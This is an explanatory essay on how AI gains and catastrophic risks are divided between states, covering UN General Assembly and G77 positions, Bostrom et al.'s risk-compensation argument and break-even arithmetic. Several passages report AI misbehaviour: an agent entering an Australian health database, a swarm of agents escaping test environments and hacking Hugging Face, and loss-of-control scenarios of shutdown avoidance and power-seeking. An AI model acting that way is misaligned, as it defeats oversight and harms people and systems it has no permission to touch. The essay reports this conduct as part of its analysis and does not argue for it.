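# Who gains from AI and who bears the risk of an AI catastrophe: the dispute between states

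## What the complaint is and who is party to it

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those companies and their home economies take most of the income from it. The basic complaint is that the gains are concentrated in a few places, while a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could harm every country, including the many that build no such models and earn little from them.

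Governments have taken up the complaint quickly. Khalilur Rahman, President of the United Nations General Assembly, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change. Rahman summed up their questions as who designs the technology, who benefits and who assumes the risks. Scholars had mostly not asked these questions. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, Chesterman (2025) observed that debates over AI usually weigh its benefits against its risks for the world as a whole, and less often ask who will win and who will lose.

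### Three claims in one complaint

People who make the complaint tend to treat three claims as one, though each can be true while the others are false. The first is that the gains are unequal. The second is that everyone shares the risk, or that it falls hardest on those who gain least. The third is that the people who bear the risk had no say in taking it.

The gains from AI could be unequal even if the technology were perfectly safe. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the steam engine and mechanized production. According to the report, most countries were poor in 1800 and incomes hardly differed between regions, but industrialization then drove them apart. AI could have the same effect, and a country could fall behind even under rules it had voted for.

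The claim about risk is also independent of the other claims. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. That would be just as true if the world split AI's income equally and put every decision to a vote. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, on the day Bengio spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that acts toward a goal with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. The incident was far short of a catastrophe, but Australia's wealth and ready access to AI did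 not prevent it.

The countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least influence on the rules for it, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technology. Chesterman cites a 2024 count by a UN advisory body, which found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of the prominent international efforts to govern AI that it examined, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. An excluded state would have a grievance even if AI were harmless and cheap for everyone.

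These counts measure who takes part in talks about rules, not who decides what to build. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs, notes that private firms make many decisions about safeguards, access and release. Ordinary Americans have no vote in those firms either, but unlike Kenyans, they have a government with legal power over the firms.

When all three claims hold, the result is a risk externality, in which one party's activity places a risk on others who do not control the activity and are not paid for bearing the risk. Fixing one part of this does not fix the rest. For example, benefit-sharing arrangements pass gains from AI to countries that do not build it. Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found that people who call for such arrangements typically have at least one of three motives: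 inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries, or geopolitical advantage. Payment for bearing a risk is not among them. A generous scheme built on those motives would answer the complaint about gains without reducing the danger.

### What frontier AI is and who builds it

A general-purpose model can do, or adapt to, many tasks. The same system may write software, translate, answer questions about chemistry and, when it works as an agent, carry out a plan over many steps. This breadth makes such models valuable but also makes their misuse hard to prevent. The term "frontier model" refers to whichever models are currently the most advanced, not to a fixed level of ability.

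Few organizations can afford the computing power, data and engineers needed to train a frontier model. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms produced about nine in ten of these models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and almost all of the leading general-purpose models come from American and Chinese companies. The best-known American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

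A few other economies supply essential hardware. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them. Both economies earn a good deal from frontier AI without building the models. The Panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up, so many wealthy countries cannot inspect the AI they use. The division between those who build frontier AI and those who depend on it is therefore not the same as the division between rich and poor, although states at the United Nations often argue as if it were.

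### What counts as a catastrophe

At the launch of the Panel's report in July 2026, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). "Catastrophic" covers events of very different sizes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over repeated anonymous rounds. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions.

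That finding is alarming but easy to misread. A single large hurricane has cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that the different thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the percentages summarize what experts believe, not measured frequencies. They cite a much lower estimate for human extinction, roughly 3% this century, from an earlier forecasting tournament. Distinguishing three grades of catastrophe makes the dispute between states easier to understand.

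The gravest catastrophe is extinction. One route to it is loss of control, which ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Another is a weapon, most likely biological, that AI helps someone to make. Extinction would harm a farmer in Malawi and a programmer in San Francisco equally, so a complaint about it has to rest on who gained from taking the risk and who chose to take it.

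Below that come large but survivable disasters, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a cyberattack that takes down power grids and payment systems across a continent. The harm would be uneven. The Panel judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, because it has less capacity to limit the damage and recover. It also reported that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The concentration of power, which Bengio included in his list of threats for the Security Council, fits this scale badly, because lasting control of the world by one firm or government would be a disaster for most people but would greatly benefit a few.

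The remaining grade is economic disruption, which need not kill anyone. In one scenario that the Panel cites, near-complete automation raises output about tenfold while wages fall sharply and labor's share of income falls toward zero. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case in which AI able to do most intellectual work leaves people in the Global South "functionally irrelevant" to the world economy. It is not obvious who would lose most, because an International Monetary Fund analysis that the Panel also cites found jobs in emerging and developing economies less exposed to AI than jobs elsewhere.

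The grades matter for remedies as well as for blame. Somebody could in principle pay compensation after a survivable disaster or an economic collapse, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

### The parties

The United States and China are the main producing states, meaning those whose companies build frontier AI. The US government has resisted giving the United Nations authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance." President Donald Trump has called concern about AI risk a "hoax," according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

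The companies disagree with Trump about that. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives from three of them briefed the Security Council at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic named biological weapons and loss of control as the major risks. So developing countries that object to the danger have to prove that it exists to the American president, but not to the companies building AI.

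The largest bloc on the other side is the Group of 77 (G77), which developing countries founded in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. It negotiates at the United Nations as the Group of 77 and China. In July 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the group, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for money, technology, training and computing capacity (Group of 77 and China, 2026). The statement endorsed safe AI under human oversight in general terms but did not mention catastrophe.

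A common statement by many governments has to leave out whatever they disagree about, and they disagree about a lot on AI. India, Nigeria and Tuvalu are all developing countries but have little else in common here. India has 1.4 billion people and a large software industry. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that India's foreign minister used the September debate to assert each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, objected to leading with the risks: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Tuvalu has about ten thousand people on low-lying atolls in the Pacific and no prospect of training a frontier model.

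Other states took different positions during the same week of debate. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected regulation in advance of harm and promised AI companies limited liability and tax incentives. Pakistan came closest to making both halves of the complaint. Its foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that slowing it must not become a way for a few countries or companies to control access.

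The African Union has 55 member states, most of which also belong to the G77. African ministers can argue, as most other developing countries cannot, that AI hardware depends on minerals from their countries. At the General Assembly, the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, and South Africa tied its call for an African role in making the rules to the continent's critical minerals. This claim to a share rests on Africa's role as a supplier, so it would hold whether or not AI is dangerous.

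Small island developing states are a United Nations category of about forty small, mostly low-lying countries. Most have small economies, so they have little influence as customers. Their case rests more on principle. The Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should have had the chance to shape its rules. Many of these countries have made similar arguments about climate change for decades.

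Policy institutes and civil society networks also speak for the Global South, alongside governments. The South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries run jointly, insisted in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide the governance of AI alone. Civil society networks go further. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes two that see AI as a continuation of colonial economics, in which poorer countries supply labor, minerals, energy and water but have no power over the result.

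### China's double place

China appears on both sides of this dispute. Its companies build frontier models, but it also calls itself a developing country and joins in the statements of the G77, often called "the G77 and China." It does not consider itself a full member of the group, but has supported it politically and financially for decades.

The arrangement gives the G77 the backing of a permanent member of the Security Council that has technology to offer, and it lets China side with the countries asking for access instead of being one of those asked. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), reported that Ambassador Jia Guide presented the country in July 2026 as a pioneer in building other countries' AI capacity. Jia added that states have a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides.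 That argument defends smaller countries' independence, but it is also one that a challenger in the market would want them to accept. Lean cites a RAND analysis in which American language models drew about 93% of visits to the major platforms in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%.

The alliance probably limits what the G77 can say in its statements. The G77's July statement objected to the concentration of AI without naming any country. The civil society networks had no such constraint, and their joint statement, described in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, named American and Chinese corporations together as the dominant ones.

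### The positions and what divides them

Some people hold that the builders of frontier AI are imposing a risk on the rest of the world. Researchers, including Abungu in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, have pressed this view more than governments have. ITU reported that in the UN's consultations before July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The G77's official position is that developing countries are missing out on the gains from AI and on the power to shape it. Others borrow from climate law and argue that those who build AI owe more than those who do not. The producing states and the companies reply to all of these arguments, but their replies differ. The parties dispute the facts about how far the gains spread and whom a catastrophe would hurt. They also disagree about whether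 a government can ask for more AI while objecting to its dangers, and whether anything like the climate regime could work for a disaster that has not happened yet.

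## The view that a risk is being imposed on people who gain little from it

People who hold this view accept all three claims in the complaint: the gains are unequal, everyone shares the risk, and most people had no say in taking it. They also believe it is wrong to put other people in serious danger for your own gain unless those people agree or at least share in the gain. They need not think that an AI catastrophe is likely.

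If all of this is true, the builders are wronging people now, even if no catastrophe ever happens, just as a drunk driver wrongs the other people on the road even when he hits nobody.

The companies' admission that the danger is real strengthens the complaint, because a company that knowingly goes ahead has less excuse than one that never suspected a danger. It is also hard to deny that nobody asked most of the world's people for permission. The claim that these people gain little is easier to challenge, and the moral claim needs the most defense.

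### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, defended the moral claim in a short passage on dividing the gains from AI. They assumed that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities) could arrive this century, and that the transition would carry some risk of human extinction. Everyone would bear that risk, including people who took no part in the project. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argued that because she would share the risk, fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

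The paper looks for policy changes that people with very different values would have reason to support, rather than defending one moral theory. It therefore concludes only that, to the extent that people care about fairness, they should want AI development to compensate everyone it endangers or share the benefits with them. It does not specify an amount. The word "commensurate" suggests a share that grows with the risk, but its summary says only that everybody should get "some share of the benefit," which could be tiny.

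They also proposed the Risk Compensation Principle, a general rule that policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, especially when full compensation after the harm would be impossible. Ordinary liability law makes companies pay for the damage they do, but it gives a company no reason to worry about a disaster that would kill everyone who might sue, or one that would cost far more than the company owns.

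Bostrom and colleagues warned against applying the principle in a way that discourages useful experiments. Innovators often help people who never pay them, and charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for those benefits could be worse than doing neither. If AI finds a cheap malaria drug, the girl's village gains without buying anything from an AI company, and a fair account of what the builders owe her would have to subtract that benefit.

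This argument also applies to people in rich countries who gain little from AI. A warehouse worker in Ohio who owns no shares in an AI company is in much the same position as the girl. The argument becomes a dispute between states only if the gains don't cross borders, or if the harm falls more heavily on some countries than on others.

### Six harms to the Global South

In a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Abungu and four co-authors argued that the harm from "highly capable AI" would fall more heavily on the Global South. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Their definition of the Global South excludes China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. They describe six harms and connect each to conditions in Global South countries.

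The economic harm comes from losing the advantage of cheap labor. Many poorer countries have tried to grow by selling it, in factories and more recently online. The co-authors expect AI to take the online work first. A company that pays for telemarketing or IT support abroad could bring the work home and automate it. Robots could later let companies do the same with factory work. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they don't compete on cheap labor, and they and China would get most of the productivity gains.

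AI could make war more likely and more destructive. Leaders who send machines instead of soldiers face less anger at home, and a small group with autonomous drones could attack on a scale that now takes many people. AI might also guide untrained people through making a biological weapon. The danger is greatest where wars are already common, and Africa alone had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Abungu and co-authors argue that armed groups in poor countries could get hold of such systems, because foreign powers already arm factions in other countries' wars, smugglers already move drones, and prices will probably fall.

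The third harm is lasting dictatorship. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock, censor what they write and send them threats, and automated weapons would carry out orders that a soldier might refuse out of conscience. Citizens of many Global South countries would have little protection, because courts are often corrupt, civil society groups lack money, and data protection laws are missing or poorly enforced.

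Manipulation is the harm with the weakest evidence. The co-authors expect AI that knows a lot about its users and talks like a friend to be very good at changing users' minds. They think people in the Global South would be easier targets because people there trust AI more and have less schooling. The claim about trust rests partly on a survey by Gillespie and colleagues that found higher trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, although the co-authors' own definition of the Global South excludes China. The claim about schooling cites Siani and Green, who found that better-educated people were less likely to believe scientific misinformation. Resisting a skilled AI persuader may be different, and it is not clear that a university degree would help much.

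The cultural harm comes from how developers train models. Internet text over-represents some parts of the world, and developers then adjust their models using human ratings or written principles, which reflect the values of the people who supply them. Tao and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more secular answers than the older GPT-3, and attributed the difference to training on human ratings. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt such models, people will encounter Western norms in everyday services. The co-authors doubt that further training on local data would do much to change this.

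Finally, AI could cause mass death, possibly extinction, by pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want, and human raters sometimes reward bad behavior by mistake. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and seek power. Abungu et al. call mass death "particularly unjust" when technology that mainly benefits the Global North causes it in the Global South. In 2024 they illustrated the problem of unintended goals with a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. There is now much better evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated on an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

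Only some of these harms fit the charge of an imposed risk. Mass death from a system that escapes its developers' control fits it well, since the victims would have had no part in the decision to build it. War and repression depend partly on choices made by people in the Global South, so an AI company would share the blame with, for example, a general who buys drones. The economic harm comes mostly from competition. People often lose their livelihoods to better machines, and the law does not usually treat that as an injury, so the claim that AI's builders owe something for it needs a separate argument about economic justice.

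Abungu and co-authors want governments to seek influence over the risk itself by forming coalitions and pressing AI companies and Western states while the technology is still under development. They think national rules would offer limited protection, partly because users could get around a block on foreign models. Their recommendations do not include compensation.

### What UN officials have said

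Officials have voiced parts of this argument, though usually not the part about extinction. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments in Geneva that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His remark followed a passage on how fast companies are deploying AI that can affect economies, work, elections and security. He went on to discuss forged evidence, autonomous weapons and children harmed by chatbots, but never mentioned extinction.

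Guterres did complain in the speech that most nations have had no say in the decisions that will shape their futures. He came closest to connecting burdens with benefits when he said that people living near data centers often bear the burden without the information they need or the benefits they deserve. A week earlier, he had warned that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (United Nations, 2026).

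By September the UN Secretary-General was using stronger language, naming runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as the Center on International Cooperation noted. But he told the General Assembly that the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight rather than the technology itself, according to Moyo (2026), *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. He was criticizing how governments and companies manage AI, and a person can make that criticism and still want much more AI.

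Rahman asked who benefits from AI and who assumes the risks, which comes close to the full argument. According to a Reuters report in Dunya News, he also asked who is accountable when harm occurs. The report calls him the foreign minister of Bangladesh, but UN News' *‘This is not 1945’* (2026) says he had already left that post, so the questions were not one developing country's accusation. Global Issues reported his conclusion that a handful of countries and companies should not control the technologies that shape everyone's future, which is mainly a point about power rather than danger.

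### When the gamble breaks even

The risk of catastrophe at which a country breaks even depends on how much it stands to gain from AI. Suppose a country values everything it has, including its people's lives, at 1. If AI goes well, the country ends up with 1 + g, where g is its gain as a fraction of that value. If AI causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p, the country loses everything. On average it ends up with (1 − p)(1 + g). It breaks even when this equals 1, which means p = g/(1 + g).

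The table shows the break-even risk for several gains. The last column uses a risk of 3%, the estimate Saeri and colleagues cite for human extinction this century.

| Gain if AI goes well | Risk at which the gamble breaks even | Average result if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% loss |
| 4% | 3.8% | 0.9% gain |
| 10% | 9.1% | 6.7% gain |
| 50% | 33.3% | 45.5% gain |

If a rich country stands to gain 10% and a poor one 1%, and both face the same 3% risk from the same models, the risk is a good bet only for the rich country. If the rich country decides alone, it will go ahead, and it could do so without any ill will toward the poor country.

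Using forecasts of economic growth for g probably overstates the gain, because most of what people value is not income. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News. If g were 4%, the gamble would break even at a risk of 1 in 26. Few people would accept a 1 in 26 chance of death, for themselves and everyone they know, in return for a 4% raise.

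The result reverses if the poor country stands to gain more, which could easily happen because the same amount of money matters more to people who have little. An extra $1,000 a year is 2% of a $50,000 income but doubles an income of $1,000. Better medicine would also save more lives where more people die of treatable diseases. Suppose the poor country would gain 50% and the rich country 10%, and the risk is 20%. The poor country comes out 20% ahead on average, and the rich country 12% behind. The rich country now wants to stop, but stopping would deprive the poor country of a large expected gain. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argued that people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival may want superintelligence to come fast enough to save them. On these numbers, Shettima's objection to "paranoia" is a reasonable defense of Nigeria's interests.

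The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, but only if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Guterres also hopes for decades of progress in years, but he pointed out that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that electricity is still arriving. A poor country's gain therefore depends on a lot of further work, while its exposure to the risk does not. For example, a new drug does nothing for a village without a clinic, but an engineered pandemic could still reach that village.

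The arithmetic also leaves out some things that matter:

- Many catastrophes would be survivable. If a country would lose only a fraction L of what it has, the break-even risk is g/(g + L). With a gain of 1%, a country that would lose a fifth of everything breaks even at 4.8%, while a more fragile country that would lose half breaks even at 2%.
- Companies keep training new models, so the gamble repeats. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 9.6% over ten years, which is already too much for a country whose total gain over the decade is 10%.
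- A bet that is good on average can still be a bad one to take. A government could reasonably refuse even favorable odds when the stake is its entire population.

### Whether sharing the gains is enough

Sharing the gains from AI could make the gamble a good one for every country. At a risk of 3%, each country would need a gain of at least 3.1%. Providing that gain might cost very little if AI makes its builders extremely rich. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. They argue that the most important thing then would be for the state to give more than zero.

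But a country that gains on average from a risk may still object to how it came to bear that risk. Suppose a man stores explosives in his basement and mails a check to every house on the street. The checks make the situation less unfair, and some neighbors may be glad of the money. Most would still think he should have asked, and some would want the explosives gone whatever he paid. Bostrom and colleagues say that fairness requires sharing the benefits, but they do not say that sharing them gives anyone permission to impose the risk. Elsewhere in the paper they stress that it often matters enormously whether people agree to something or have it forced on them.

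A rule that nobody may endanger anyone without consent would forbid almost everything, including flying airplanes over houses and driving near pedestrians. Most people accept such risks because they are tiny, because nearly everyone both creates them and benefits from them, and because voters can change the rules. With frontier AI, however, experts do not consider the risk tiny, Malawi does not expose California to a comparable risk, and Malawians cannot vote on Californian law.

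Sharing the gains from AI would make the situation less one-sided, but it would not reduce the risk or give the people exposed to it a vote. It might even make the risk harder to reduce, because a government that receives a share of AI's income has a reason to want development to continue. So sharing is probably enough to justify a very small risk, but imposing a risk of several percent would still be unacceptable, though less unfair.

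### Whether a government can agree for its people

Nobody can ask eight billion people individually whether they accept the risk, so any consent would have to come from their governments. Governments already do something like this when they license nuclear power plants or enter military alliances. People usually regard such decisions as legitimate if the government could have refused, understood the risk, and answers to the people who bear it.

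A government cannot protect its people from a global AI catastrophe by refusing the risk, because the harm can come from a model trained elsewhere. Giving every state a veto would solve this, but it would let any one of the UN's 193 members stop the technology. A majority vote would be more practical, and fairer than the current arrangement, but the outvoted states would still bear a risk they had not consented to. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would have the same limitation. A license from the United States government would give Americans some control, but Malawians would have none unless their government also had a part in granting it.

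Few governments understand the risk well enough to agree to it. The UN's scientific panel warned that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt," according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In 2024, Abungu and co-authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. Some AI companies want to help. Xinhua reported that Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries cooperate on evaluation and verification systems. These would let states assess what frontier models can do, so governments would at least know what they were agreeing to.

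The hardest problem is that a government's interests may differ from its people's. A repressive government might count better surveillance as a gain from AI and accept the risk of catastrophe because AI would help it stay in power, while its citizens bore both the repression and the risk. AI could also distort consent in democracies. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader," a system so persuasive that people's agreement would no longer mean much.

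Even an honest and well-informed democracy could not correct a decision that led to extinction. Voters can normally replace a government that took a bad risk, and the next government can try to repair the damage, but after an extinction there would be no next government. People could not move away from the risk, as they can from a nuclear plant, and the children who would never be born have no vote. These problems arise in the producing states too, so it is doubtful that the American or Chinese government has the authority to accept a risk of extinction for its own citizens, and neither has any authority to accept it for Kenya's.

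## The view that AI is first a question of development: the G77 at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

At the United Nations, governments of developing countries complain mainly of exclusion, because most of them can neither build frontier AI nor influence those who do. They seldom accuse anyone of risking their citizens' lives. People who think AI's builders are endangering the world might want them to slow down, but a slowdown alone would not help a government that complains of having no data centers, and it might preserve the lead of those who have them.

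### What the G77 asked for

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva open to every member state. It made four requests:

- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation. The group wants more than training courses: it asked for stronger universities, research centers and regulators, along with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure.
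- Governments should put into practice the voluntary financing options that the Secretary-General had set out in a report, so that developing countries can pay for equipment and people.
- The Dialogue should lead to practical work, by helping countries find partners, technical cooperation and expertise within the UN system.
- The UN's scientific panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies should work together, with the panel supplying evidence, governments giving political direction and the agencies helping countries to act.

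Most of the group's case concerns capacity and financing, which would be expensive, while its requests about the Dialogue and about coordination would cost little.

The G77 wants the capacity to shape AI as well as cheap access to chatbots. Uruguay said that the next divide would increasingly be about this capacity to develop AI, govern it and adapt it to national conditions. If an American company gave everyone in Senegal free use of its best model, Senegal would still lack this capacity. The company could change the model, start charging for it or withdraw it, and Senegal could not stop it. The UN panel's figures support the group's description of the problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China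 about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else, including Europe and Japan.

The group asked for voluntary contributions. In climate negotiations, the same bloc has argued for decades that industrialized countries owe it support, but in Geneva it presented closing the AI divide as good for all countries rather than as a debt. So even if rich governments met all four requests in full, they would not be compensating any country for bearing a risk.

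Other organizations in Geneva wanted obligations. The South Centre called for mandatory technology transfer and for treating training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others use their data and earn something from it. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), demanding an end to "AI extractivism," action against corporate impunity and investment in public computing power. They also wanted governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate-law principle that all states must act but that their duties depend on their means and how much they contributed to the problem. Their complaint about the labor, minerals and water that poorer countries supply concerns harm that people already suffer, not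 the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why the group did not mention catastrophe

Uruguay endorsed "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI late in its speech, then added that countries would need concrete support to apply these principles. It did not mention extinction, loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or any other global disaster.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes on the agenda in Geneva, and the panel had published its report five days earlier. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report found that AI agents' capacity to handle software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lagged behind. Uruguay welcomed the report as confirmation of what developing countries had been saying, but cited only its findings on concentration and unequal access.

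The voting record suggests that developing countries believe in the danger of an AI catastrophe and care about it. In 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 118 to 9 for a draft resolution on the risks of building AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to a UN press release. The G77 has more than 130 members and the UN has 193, so more than fifty of the votes in favor must have come from the group. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI system would be a catastrophe, and these governments were willing to take a position on that risk when they had a specific text to vote on.

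A better explanation is that a joint statement leaves out whatever its signatories dispute. They all want money and technology, but a warning about frontier AI would probably have offended Nigeria and China, among others. The lack of a warning is therefore better evidence of what the members could agree on than of what any one of them believes.

There may also have been a tactical reason. A government that calls a technology a threat to humanity gives those who own it a reason not to share it. An American official could, for example, cite the warning to refuse a request for advanced chips.

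On the most charitable reading, the group sees capacity as a route to safety. A government without engineers cannot test a model, investigate an accident or enforce a rule. The South Centre made this connection openly, asking that developing countries have institutions able to test and verify AI systems and a part in setting "safety approaches." The argument is reasonable in part, because regulators who can test models would help a country limit misuse within its borders. But university courses and data centers in Uruguay would not reduce the chance that a model trained in California escapes its developers' control. The G77 did not say which kind of capacity should come first.

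The G77 could have made a stronger argument about risk using the UN's own material. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, warned that nobody understands AI well enough to control it fully, that the people who deploy it are not accountable for systems they don't understand, and that the harmful side effects are likely to be global. This comes close to describing a risk externality. The G77 repeated the report's concern about who has AI but not its concern about accountability.

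### How developing countries got their seats

Guterres formed the advisory body in October 2023, and its members served as individuals, not as representatives of governments or companies. The body's best-known finding, which Chesterman cites, is that 118 countries had joined none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven included the OECD's principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety. Among the 118 were 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group.

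The count slightly overstates the exclusion. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which developing countries had helped to adopt. The count therefore measures exclusion from gatherings that chose their own members. But those gatherings included the summits where governments first discussed the dangers of frontier AI together, so most developing countries were absent from the discussion of catastrophe.

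The United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The Assembly adopted the American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Morning Star, a British newspaper, counted 123 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese text, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, passed unanimously in July. It called for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. That wording also suited China, whose companies faced American limits on buying advanced chips. Both texts promised that AI would serve development and neither was binding, which probably helps explain why nobody voted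 against them.

In September 2024, governments adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for cooperation on digital technology. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* reports that the compact included two of the advisory body's recommendations, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The General Assembly created both by consensus on August 26, 2025, through resolution 79/325, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next month, Guterres told the Security Council that the panel and dialogue would give "every country a seat at the table," according to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

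The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. It approved them over American objections, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Two are American and two are Chinese, which together is a tenth of the panel, although American and Chinese institutions produced almost nine-tenths of the notable AI models of 2025. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

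Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva. In total, more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, said that many governments had been eager to "finally have a say," according to the UN transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment," a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

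The result was much more modest than a charter. The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, published a summary of the discussion, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part. They saw governments and other participants converging in four areas: AI's promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity, the persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these areas concerns catastrophic risk. The co-chairs adopted the G77's central idea, that countries need capacity and not just access. They were more cautious than the group about the UN's role. The G77 had called the UN the most legitimate forum for cooperation on AI, while the co-chairs wrote that it offers "a distinctive convening platform."

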